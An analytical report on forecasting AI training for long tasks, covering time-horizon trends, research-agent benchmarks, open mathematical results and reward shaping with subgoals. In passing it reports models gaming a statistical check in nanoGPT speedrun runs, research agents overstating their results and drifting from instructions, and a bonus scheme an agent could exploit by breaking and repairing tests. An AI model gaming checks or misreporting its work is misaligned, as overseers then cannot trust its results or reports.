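Here t is the human time, a reflects the model's ability, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

AI time horizons are growing faster than before. METR's original study, which covered models from 2019 to 2025, found that they doubled every seven months (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026). METR later found a doubling time of about four months. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the figure was about 3.6 months in METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a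 person about a working week.

That is close to the top of the range that Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January. She predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. She had revised her view by early March, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks.

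METR had to add longer tasks because it was running out of hard ones. The old set contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes in her essay that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. MirrorCode was one attempt to supply longer tasks. A METR employee, replying to a critical post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, said that MirrorCode's tasks were less representative than hoped and that models had solved many of them before the benchmark was finished.

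Human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with allowances for uncertain times and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

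Fithian raises a deeper problem with extrapolation, which is that difficulty may not keep rising with task length as it has so far. From half an hour up to about 30 hours, the limit of METR's old tasks, tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI in a fairly regular way. Between a week and a month, difficulty might barely increase or might rise steeply. The relationship also depends on the type of work, since researchers found that the time people needed poorly predicted AI success on video tasks and on a broad range of economically useful ones.

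The averages can also mislead someone who wants to estimate p. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The curve is then p = 1 / (1 + t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 40 hours, the average success rate is 9% for a ten-week project and doesn't fall to 1% until projects take about two years. If every project had the average rate, rare success would hardly be a concern for work that takes a few months.

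However, success rates differ between projects. Fithian found that when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, every attempt had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs. The standard curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. An average of 9% could therefore be a mix of sure successes and sure failures, as it was in GPT-5's results. The horizon gives a starting estimate for a class of projects, but a forecaster still needs evidence about the particular project.

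### Software work that is still hard to check

In many companies, no existing program or complete specification defines what new software should do. An agent can still write tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding and its program will pass them. More time doesn't help, because the agent keeps working toward the wrong result. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models still have trouble working out what users want, following unwritten rules and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

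Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as calculating taxes, correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. The best set-up, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8% of the time. That is poor for an employer but far above the 2–3% that trainers look for. Some individual tasks could still be much harder, but the test has too few attempts to show this. The 640 attempts were split among eight set-ups and ten tasks, so each set-up tried each task about eight times, and even eight failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as 31%.

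Tests can also miss problems with code quality. In 2025, METR studied AI-written code that passed its tests but that project maintainers wouldn't accept into the main version. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions.

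Acceptable code can be common even when maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests. If a model passes the tests 60% of the time and maintainers accept half of those changes, 30% of attempts succeed. But a verifier made only of tests can't distinguish that half from the rest, so it rewards both. Training can then make the model better at passing tests without making its code easier to maintain.

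Since then, benchmark designers have tried to include quality in the score. For FrontierCode, experienced open-source maintainers wrote detailed criteria for what they would merge, and a solution that fails an essential one gets 0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the October 2026 version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are weighted, so they aren't the share of changes a maintainer would accept, but they do suggest that the best models often meet the essential criteria. The reference solutions in this version change 89% more lines than those in the previous one. Cognition sells coding agents and has an interest in how people measure them, although its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%.

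Code quality can deteriorate more in larger projects. Greenblatt found the code from his two big projects poor, though he later developed methods that he thought would have made most of it acceptable. Developers discover some kinds of poor quality only months later, when they have to rewrite half the program to add a feature, and an agent that stops when its tests pass never has to do that rewriting.

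Some faults appear only once customers are using the software. A program might pass every test and then run out of memory over three weeks, or lose a payment when two people pay at the same instant. The agent can't repair such a fault during the attempt because nothing has gone wrong yet, and the trainer has to wait to learn whether the software works. Greenblatt lists software that runs many operations at once, or across several machines, as harder to build through small improvements.

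Engineers can sometimes make these faults appear sooner by replaying recorded traffic or simulating months of heavy use in a few hours. Once they can reproduce a fault on demand, the agent can work on it like any other failing test. Whether anyone has reproduced the fault this way predicts the agent's success rate better than how long the last engineer took to repair it.

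## Judging autonomous research and end-to-end scientific work

Some research is as easy to check as software. For example, a researcher who wants a program to run faster can time it before and after a change. Other research produces a paper that only an expert can judge, or a prediction about living cells that takes an experiment to confirm.

It therefore helps to separate research that improves a fixed metric, research that produces a new finding and research that settles a question by physical experiment. The three differ in how often current models succeed, how long it takes to judge the result and how much judging it costs.

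### Improving a fixed metric

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at one version of this contest by agents using 18 models. The longest attempts lasted more than a week.

The agents had to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set level of prediction error. They started with a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry took 2,600. Each agent had eight GPUs for its experiments and information that a better recipe existed, but no internet access to look it up.

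To claim a record, an agent had to train the small model eight times with random seeds that it couldn't change, and the average error had to beat the target by a small margin. Prime Intellect estimates that the margin cut the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. One agent's code allowed two hours for this check. The rules were strict because some models in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

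The best run, by Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and the older GPT-5.5 8.1%. No run matched the human record, and none found a fundamentally new method.

Whether success is rare in this contest depends on how a trainer defines it. Almost every model beat the starting recipe at least once, but none of the 153 attempts beat the human record. A trainer could instead use the number of steps as the reward, without choosing a pass threshold. Two attempts that ended at 3,000 and 3,050 steps would then earn different rewards, which would give GRPO a training signal.

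The 153 failures to beat the record are weaker evidence than they look, because each model had only eight or nine runs on average. A model that could beat the record one time in ten would still have about a 40% chance of failing every time. The published scores, by contrast, overstate how well the models typically do, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs in most cases, picked the best after 24 hours and continued it if it looked promising.

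Most models had similar ideas, and the better ones were more careful with evidence. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad trial or mistook their own bugs for proof that it didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline trials and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

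Agents could also improve the feedback they received. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the rankings. An agent with a good estimate of this variation can recognise smaller improvements.

Training on the speedrun itself would be slow but possible. A 24-hour attempt on eight GPUs uses 192 GPU-hours. With groups of 16 attempts, as in the earlier examples, 90 updates would take three months and about 276,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $830,000, excluding the agents' tokens. Longer attempts get better results, though. Fable 5 closed only about 41% of the gap in its first day and needed 8.7 days to reach its best score. With attempts of that length, 90 updates would take more than two years.

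Models have also become good at choosing experiments, which people often regard as a matter of taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. On this measure, models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

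People working with AI also make faster progress when they have a better model. In a pilot from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. This suggests that progress on scored research tasks continues as models improve, though it doesn't show how often agents succeed on their own.

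### Inventing a method

Models rarely solve some research problems even when a fixed metric scores the results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

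Fable 5 closed more than four-fifths of the gap to the human record in the speedrun and almost none of it in Epoch AI's task. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks and budgets differed and the speedrun figure is the best of several runs. A plausible reason for the contrast is that Epoch AI's task required something closer to a new idea. The winning techniques in the speedrun all resembled ones in the literature, so an agent could make a lot of progress by combining and tuning known methods.

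Rewarding small gains during training may lead an agent to refine an old method instead of inventing a new one. The agent can earn 15% of the gain by adjusting the old method, and further adjustments may never turn it into the new one. The reward is no longer zero everywhere, but the new method can remain as hard to find as before.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Their results show how quickly a test of invention can lose its value, because once a solution is public, later models may learn it during pre-training. A rise in scores after publication is therefore weak evidence that models have become more inventive.

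### Answering an open research question

Much research has no agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who had written them to grade the results. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character.

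Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't get the answers from the web or from their training. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional GPU credit and full web access. The papers' authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. However, the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

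Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons for the failures. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research and drew conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They responded to setbacks without much creativity, usually by narrowing their claims. They rarely abandoned a failing approach and started again. They managed their time and money poorly, and they gradually stopped following instructions.

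The agent studying personas, for example, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist, which the grader called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

Each agent could get feedback along the way by sending drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but it listed serious ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The share of important mistakes they repaired, as defined in the earlier error formula, was close to zero. Answering an objection to hand-picked data requires a different experiment, whereas a failing software test often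 points to a fault that an agent can fix in minutes.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and this run also made no novel contribution. Three failures in three runs are only weak evidence that success was rare, since they are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. The logs are better evidence, because the runs went wrong in much the same way. The repeat run differed mainly in how it mismanaged its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

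There are reasons to be cautious about the result. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's study. Labs have since released stronger models.

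Even if the success rate rose to a few per cent, verdicts of this quality would be too expensive for training. Each one requires days of work from an expert on the exact question. A group of 16 attempts at one question would use up to $48,000 of model credit and need 16 reviews. Over 90 updates, the attempts would take about a year and a half and cost up to $4.3 million, and experts would have to review 1,440 papers.

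Ordinary peer review is cheaper but unreliable. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, so readers can't infer the success rate from a published success. AI reviewers would be cheaper still, but in this study they reviewed only poor papers, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

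### Research tasks inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies usually give agents part of a project, which is much easier than a whole one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on 18 November. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

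The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models. Even 25% is about ten times the rate trainers look for, so rare success isn't a general obstacle to training on tasks like these.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase since March doesn't measure capability alone. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company made similar estimates in September. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which favours work that is easy to check. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one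 human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Failures compound over a whole project, as they do over the steps of a single task. If an agent has a 35% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks, it will complete all ten without help about once in 36,000 attempts. If a researcher can tell when a task has failed and have the agent try again, the ten tasks take about 29 tries in total on average. People at OpenAI still provide much of that judgement, since they set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

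METR's evaluation-design task tests some of this judgement directly. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, so a reward based on usefulness would have been zero every time, even though the models were improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those from a year ago as "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet METR's bar even if its researchers would not use it.

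A trend like this is hard to extrapolate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, which is a reason not to assume that a model can replace the human judges.

### Open mathematical problems

In 2026, AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody could have rewarded a model for solving them beforehand, because no attempt had succeeded. These results are the strongest counterexample to the view that rare success limits what models can do.

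In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that many problems are hard. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859.

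This was possible partly because attempting a proof requires only computing. Solving an open problem also takes just one success, whereas training takes many. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a company might pay the average cost of $1 million to prove a famous theorem, even though almost every training group would contain only failures. A large search can therefore solve a task long before anyone can train a model on it.

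Exact checking makes such a search practical. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An agent with such a checker can discard thousands of faulty proofs without asking a mathematician to read them, and can check an intermediate result before building on it.

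Being able to make many attempts and check them exactly wouldn't be enough if the model searched blindly. In July, a counterexample found with Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must therefore have focused its search on promising candidates.

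That ability most likely comes from transfer from other mathematics. Trainers have a huge number of easier problems with answers that a program can check, and pre-training also includes proofs. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs had targeted and where correctness is easy to check automatically. As with the star puzzles, practice on solvable problems can raise the success rate on one that nobody has solved.

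A solved problem shows that the success rate was above zero, but not how far above. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives some indication that success was not a fluke. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation on 16 October without human input, ten days before OpenAI released its result. Two companies are unlikely to reach the same answer in the same month unless their models were both reasonably close to being able to find it. Researchers then posted simpler proofs within days.

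A forecaster still shouldn't assume that any particular open problem will be solved soon. Solutions attract much more attention than failed attempts, and P versus NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science, remains open. The mathematical results are most relevant to other fields, such as algorithm design, where answers can be checked exactly with little effort and problems have many easier versions. They are less relevant to questions like the one about personas, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

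### Questions that need a laboratory

In biology, a computer can often find a promising candidate much faster than a laboratory can establish what the candidate does. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 hours of agent work. The system's function was still unknown in early October, as CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

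The choice of reward would greatly affect how soon trainers could judge a result. If they rewarded agents for finding an unfamiliar system that resembles CRISPR, a computer could do much of the checking soon after the search. If they rewarded agents for finding a system that can edit genes, they would have to wait while someone made the enzymes and tested them in cells. Many candidates that look good in a database could fail that test.

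It is also unclear how much of the discovery was the agents' own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. Anthropic said in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them. If people did guide the agents towards the right area, an unguided search could succeed much less often.

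Laboratories can compensate for rare success by testing many candidates at once. If one candidate in 100 works and a laboratory tests 96 together, the chance that at least one works is about 62%. The delay is harder to overcome, because running more tests side by side doesn't make cells grow faster. If each update requires a two-week round of tests, 90 updates take about three and a half years.

Trainers can avoid the delay by using questions that laboratories have already answered. For example, a model could predict the result of a completed experiment it hasn't seen, and a program could check the prediction at once. Trainers could also reward the model for proposing candidates that score well in a computer simulation. Both approaches depend on the model's skill transferring to new experiments, and a model trained on a simulation may also learn to exploit the simulation's errors. A forecaster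 who sees rapid progress on either kind of task should ask how many of the model's new predictions a laboratory has since confirmed.

### How the tasks compare

The estimates below combine results from different models and are often based on very few attempts. The final column rates each task for current models, so the ratings can change as models improve.

| Task | Estimated success rate | Delay of verdict | Run-time feedback | Resemblance to a sparse-reward game |
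|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve on a given starting score | High for strong models; almost every model in the nanoGPT runs did so at least once | Up to a few hours | Strong: each trial returns a number | Low |
| Beat the best human score | 0 of 153 nanoGPT runs, spread over 18 models | Up to a few hours | Strong for small gains | Moderate if only a new record counts |
| Complete a delegated research task of two to eight hours | 35–46% unaided at OpenAI | Usually short, but varies by task | Often strong, as in other coding work | Low |
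| Invent a training method as good as an unseen human one | Low; neither model in Epoch AI's main test came close | As long as the training experiments take | Partial: small gains may not lead to the new method | Moderate to high |
| Write a publishable paper on an open question | Low; 0 of 3 runs by Kirgis and colleagues | Days of expert review | Available, but agents made poor use of it | High, and also hard to verify |
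| Solve a famous open mathematical problem | Unknown per attempt; several solved in 2026 | Short with a machine-checked proof, longer if people must read it | Good when a computer can check intermediate steps | High in its reward, though transfer has overcome it several times |
| Confirm a biological function in the laboratory | Unknown; depends on how good the candidates are | Weeks or longer | Weak between experiments | High, and also slow to verify |

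## Checking whether the task can be split into rewarded subgoals

If a trainer rewards subgoals as well as the final result, a first success may take dozens of attempts instead of many thousands. How much this helps depends on whether useful subgoals exist and whether anyone knows what they are.

### A sum instead of a product

Suppose a task has five stages, and an agent that reaches a stage gets through it 10% of the time. If the only reward comes at the end, an attempt has to get through all five stages to earn it, so the success rate is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. At $100 an attempt, the first success costs $10 million on average.

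Now suppose the trainer rewards every stage, and the agent can start each new stage from the point it has already reached. Each stage takes ten tries on average, so all five take 50 tries and cost at most $5,000. In general, the average numbers of tries are:

reward only at the end: 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

reward at every stage, with progress kept: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ

The economist Herbert Simon made this argument using the example of a safe in his essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on the essay, describes a safe with ten dials that have 100 settings each. A burglar who has to guess the whole combination faces 100^10 possibilities and needs about 50 billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective and gives a clue whenever one dial is right, the burglar needs about 50 trials per dial on average, or 500 in total.

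The sum applies only if the agent keeps its progress. Simon's essay also describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, Tempus has to start the watch over, while Hora, who builds subassemblies of about ten parts, loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while Hora finishes about 90% of subassemblies on the first try.

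An agent can keep its progress if the environment saves the work, so that the next attempt resumes from there, or if the policy learns the early stages well enough to repeat them in every attempt. The policy rarely learns them perfectly. If training makes each completed stage 90% reliable, completing all five stages for the first time takes about 62 attempts, not counting those needed to make the stages reliable. At 50% reliability, it takes 310. If training doesn't improve the early stages at all, the fifth stage alone takes 100,000 attempts, as many as the whole task would take without subgoals.

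Even when each stage is rewarded separately, one very hard stage can keep the cost of training high. Suppose four stages each succeed half the time and the fifth succeeds once in 100,000 tries. Rewarding the stages separately cuts the average number of attempts needed from 1.6 million to about 100,000, which still cost $10 million. A forecaster should therefore consider how hard the hardest stage is, as well as how many stages there are.

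### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding subgoals changes what the policy learns to do, sometimes for the worse. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

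Klassen gives a simpler version in which every step loses 1 point and a step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back earns a net 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. Reaching the goal earns 100 points but ends the ride.

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The trainer gives every situation s a potential, Φ(s), which is a score for how much progress it represents. Moving from s to a new situation s′ then earns this bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

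bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1; the lower it is, the less later rewards count. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential. If a step forward earns 3 points, the step back loses 3, so riding in circles no longer earns a net bonus.

The bonuses don't change which policy is best, because they shift every policy's total reward by the same amount. Over a whole attempt, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to the final potential minus the starting one. The rule sets the final potential to zero, and the agent can't change where it started. When γ is below 1, the same terms cancel once the bonuses are discounted.

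Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best, unless the trainer knows more about the task. A typical example is a bonus given whenever a test starts to pass, because an agent could break the test and repair it to earn the bonus again.

The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that these bonuses have the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how valuable each situation is, so a misleading potential gives the agent poor initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the benefit also depends on the agent's other initial estimates and on the task's own rewards, so even a correct potential can help little.

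Plain GRPO also gets no training signal from potential-based rewards when every attempt in a group fails, because it compares only the attempts' totals. Suppose the potential is the number of stages completed. An attempt that completes four stages and then fails earns four points along the way and loses all four at the end, so its total is 0, the same as for an attempt that did nothing. The trainer has to either use an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps, or let failed attempts keep their points and find another way to stop the model from pursuing points at the expense of the final goal.

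### Progressive point matching

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (September 2026), Fu, Frans and colleagues give failed attempts partial credit. They start from one reference solution per problem. A language model turns the solution into a list of reasoning points, such as "derives that the total number of schools is x + 8", and identifies which points depend on others.

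The policy then attempts the problem in its own way. The trainer divides each attempt into segments, either at its natural turns or into four equal lengths of text. A judge model reads the attempt up to the end of each segment and counts how many reference points the attempt has reached. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count, so the policy gets credit for the parts of an attempt where it made progress.

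Counting points can reward a failed attempt more than a correct one when the policy finds a different route. For example, a solution might have five points, the last of which is the answer. An attempt that reaches the first four and then gets stuck scores 4, while one that takes a shortcut and reaches only the answer scores 1.

Fu and colleagues correct this by giving full credit for skipped points once later points have made them unnecessary. Reaching the answer makes every earlier point unnecessary, so the correct attempt gets 5. They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as under a final reward alone, provided some policy can solve the problem almost every time.

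That condition is hard to meet when a task rarely succeeds, and the proof doesn't rank suboptimal policies. A policy that solves the five-point problem 10% of the time and otherwise scores zero averages 0.5 points, far less than a policy that always scores 4 but never solves the problem. Training could favour the second policy for a long time, which is useful only if its progress eventually leads to the answer.

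### How much stronger the learning signal becomes

Fu and colleagues also calculated how the signal-to-noise ratio of each update changes as tasks get longer. This ratio is the average size of an update in a given direction divided by its random variation. Their theorem assumes n reasoning points, each of which the policy reaches with the same probability p once it has reached the earlier ones.

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio as n grows |
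|---|---|
| Only for the final answer | Θ(p^(n/2)) |
| For the share of points reached, given to the whole attempt | Θ(1/√n), under further conditions |
| For new points, given to the turn that reached them | At least of order 1/log n, under further conditions |

The symbol Θ means "grows or shrinks in proportion to". With five points at p = 0.1, the first expression is about 0.003. Averaging more attempts improves the ratio only in proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, so keeping it steady as n grows takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/p^n, the same product as in the five-stage example. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated task that needed over 12 million samples to produce one success. The ratio for turn-level rewards falls very slowly with n at worst, and it rises with n when the points are independent of each other.

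The further conditions rule out tasks where progress on many points depends on one unlikely event. In the worst case Fu and colleagues constructed, the policy must complete a short chain of points before many others become available at once, and the turn-level ratio falls to about 1/√n. The theorem describes the strength of the whole update, not how soon the policy learns the last stage. When each point depends on the one before and p is 0.1, nearly all the early signal comes from the first point.

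*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that final rewards are almost as efficient as step-by-step rewards when one manageable spread of experience covers the situations that policies can reach. In some other settings, final rewards are exponentially less efficient. The favourable result may not apply to GRPO, because it is for an algorithm designed to learn from outcomes, and GRPO has no systematic way to seek out situations it hasn't tried.

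The experimental results fit the theorem better on long problems than on short ones. Fu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on artificial mathematics problems that needed 8, 16 or 24 operations. The model solved 68% of the shortest problems with a final reward and 65% with segment rewards. The figures were 8% and 42% on the 16-operation problems, and 9% and 19% on the longest. The best runs used both kinds of reward. With segment rewards alone, the model solved only 6% of the longest problems, about the same as before training.

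The test closest to a rare-success task used 382 difficult mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. With final rewards, about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training, compared with around 95% under point matching. When the trained models were given up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the success rate after ordinary GRPO was 0.4%, no better than before training. After point matching it was 3.5%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%.

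A rate of 3.5% is just above the 2–3% that trainers look for, so subgoals may only have to bring a task within reach of ordinary training. But Fu and colleagues kept only problems that the original model could sometimes finish after seeing the first ten paragraphs of a stronger model's solution. The gains also may not carry over to other problems. In a separate run on less difficult mathematics, point matching scored 26% on the training problems, compared with 20% for GRPO, but did slightly worse than GRPO on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition.

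The subgoals also had to leave the policy some freedom. When Fu and colleagues rewarded points only if they came in the same order as in the reference solution, the success rate on the hardest problems was 0.04%. One limitation they list is that they haven't tested the method on coding agents or other tasks with long series of actions.

### Four tests for proposed subgoals

A forecaster can judge a proposed set of subgoals by asking four questions. Does anyone know the subgoals before the task has been solved? Can a trainer check each one separately? Does reaching them make final success likely? Can the agent keep its progress? The table answers these questions for moving a program to another language, inventing a new training method and working out how a drug affects cells.

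| Test | Software port | New training method | Drug mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes: the old program shows what each part must do | Only the routine steps | The kinds of evidence needed, but not the answers |
| Separately checkable | Yes, usually in seconds or minutes | Yes for a measured gain, no for a promising idea | Often, but with laboratory experiments |
| Linked to final success | Usually | Weakly: small gains may lead nowhere | Partly: a true finding may not explain the drug's effect |
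| Progress can be kept | Yes, in saved versions of the code | Yes, as code and results | Yes for findings, less so for living samples |

The software port does well on all four. Each function in the old program is a subgoal, and the agent can check it by comparing the two versions. The link to final success is the weakest, because an early design mistake may not affect any test until the end. Still, the near misses on MirrorCode suggest that a trainer who rewards each additional test passed has a usable signal throughout.

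When the task is to invent a new training method, a trainer can reward an agent for reproducing the existing method, running a fair comparison or achieving a small gain. These steps may not bring the agent closer to the new idea, so this is the case with four ordinary stages and one very hard one. Once somebody publishes the method, a trainer can list the steps that lead to it, but by then the agent no longer has to invent it.

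Researchers know roughly what a convincing explanation of how the drug works requires. They might show that the drug binds to a certain protein, that cells without the protein no longer respond to the drug, and that the protein controls the process that changes in patients. An agent can earn a reward for each finding, but many drugs bind to several proteins, and the first one the agent finds may have nothing to do with the drug's benefit.

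Subgoals could still save a lot of laboratory time. If the explanation has five stages and each two-week experiment has a 10% chance of completing one, the laboratory would need 50 experiments on average, which would take almost two years if run one after another. Without intermediate results, it would need an average of 100,000 complete attempts. Testing many candidates together could cut the two years to a few months, but only if the experiments reliably distinguish useful findings from misleading ones.

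The first test is hardest to pass for the tasks that people most want to forecast, because a task is easiest to split into subgoals when someone has already solved it. Fu and colleagues took their subgoals from a finished solution, and an engineer porting a program takes them from the original program. A finished solution also helps in other ways, such as letting training start near the goal and work backwards.

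### Subgoals that models propose

Models can now propose subgoals, so a finished solution may be less necessary for splitting up a task. A project manager can divide an unfamiliar job into sensible parts without having done it, and a language model may be able to do the same because it was trained on text about many jobs.

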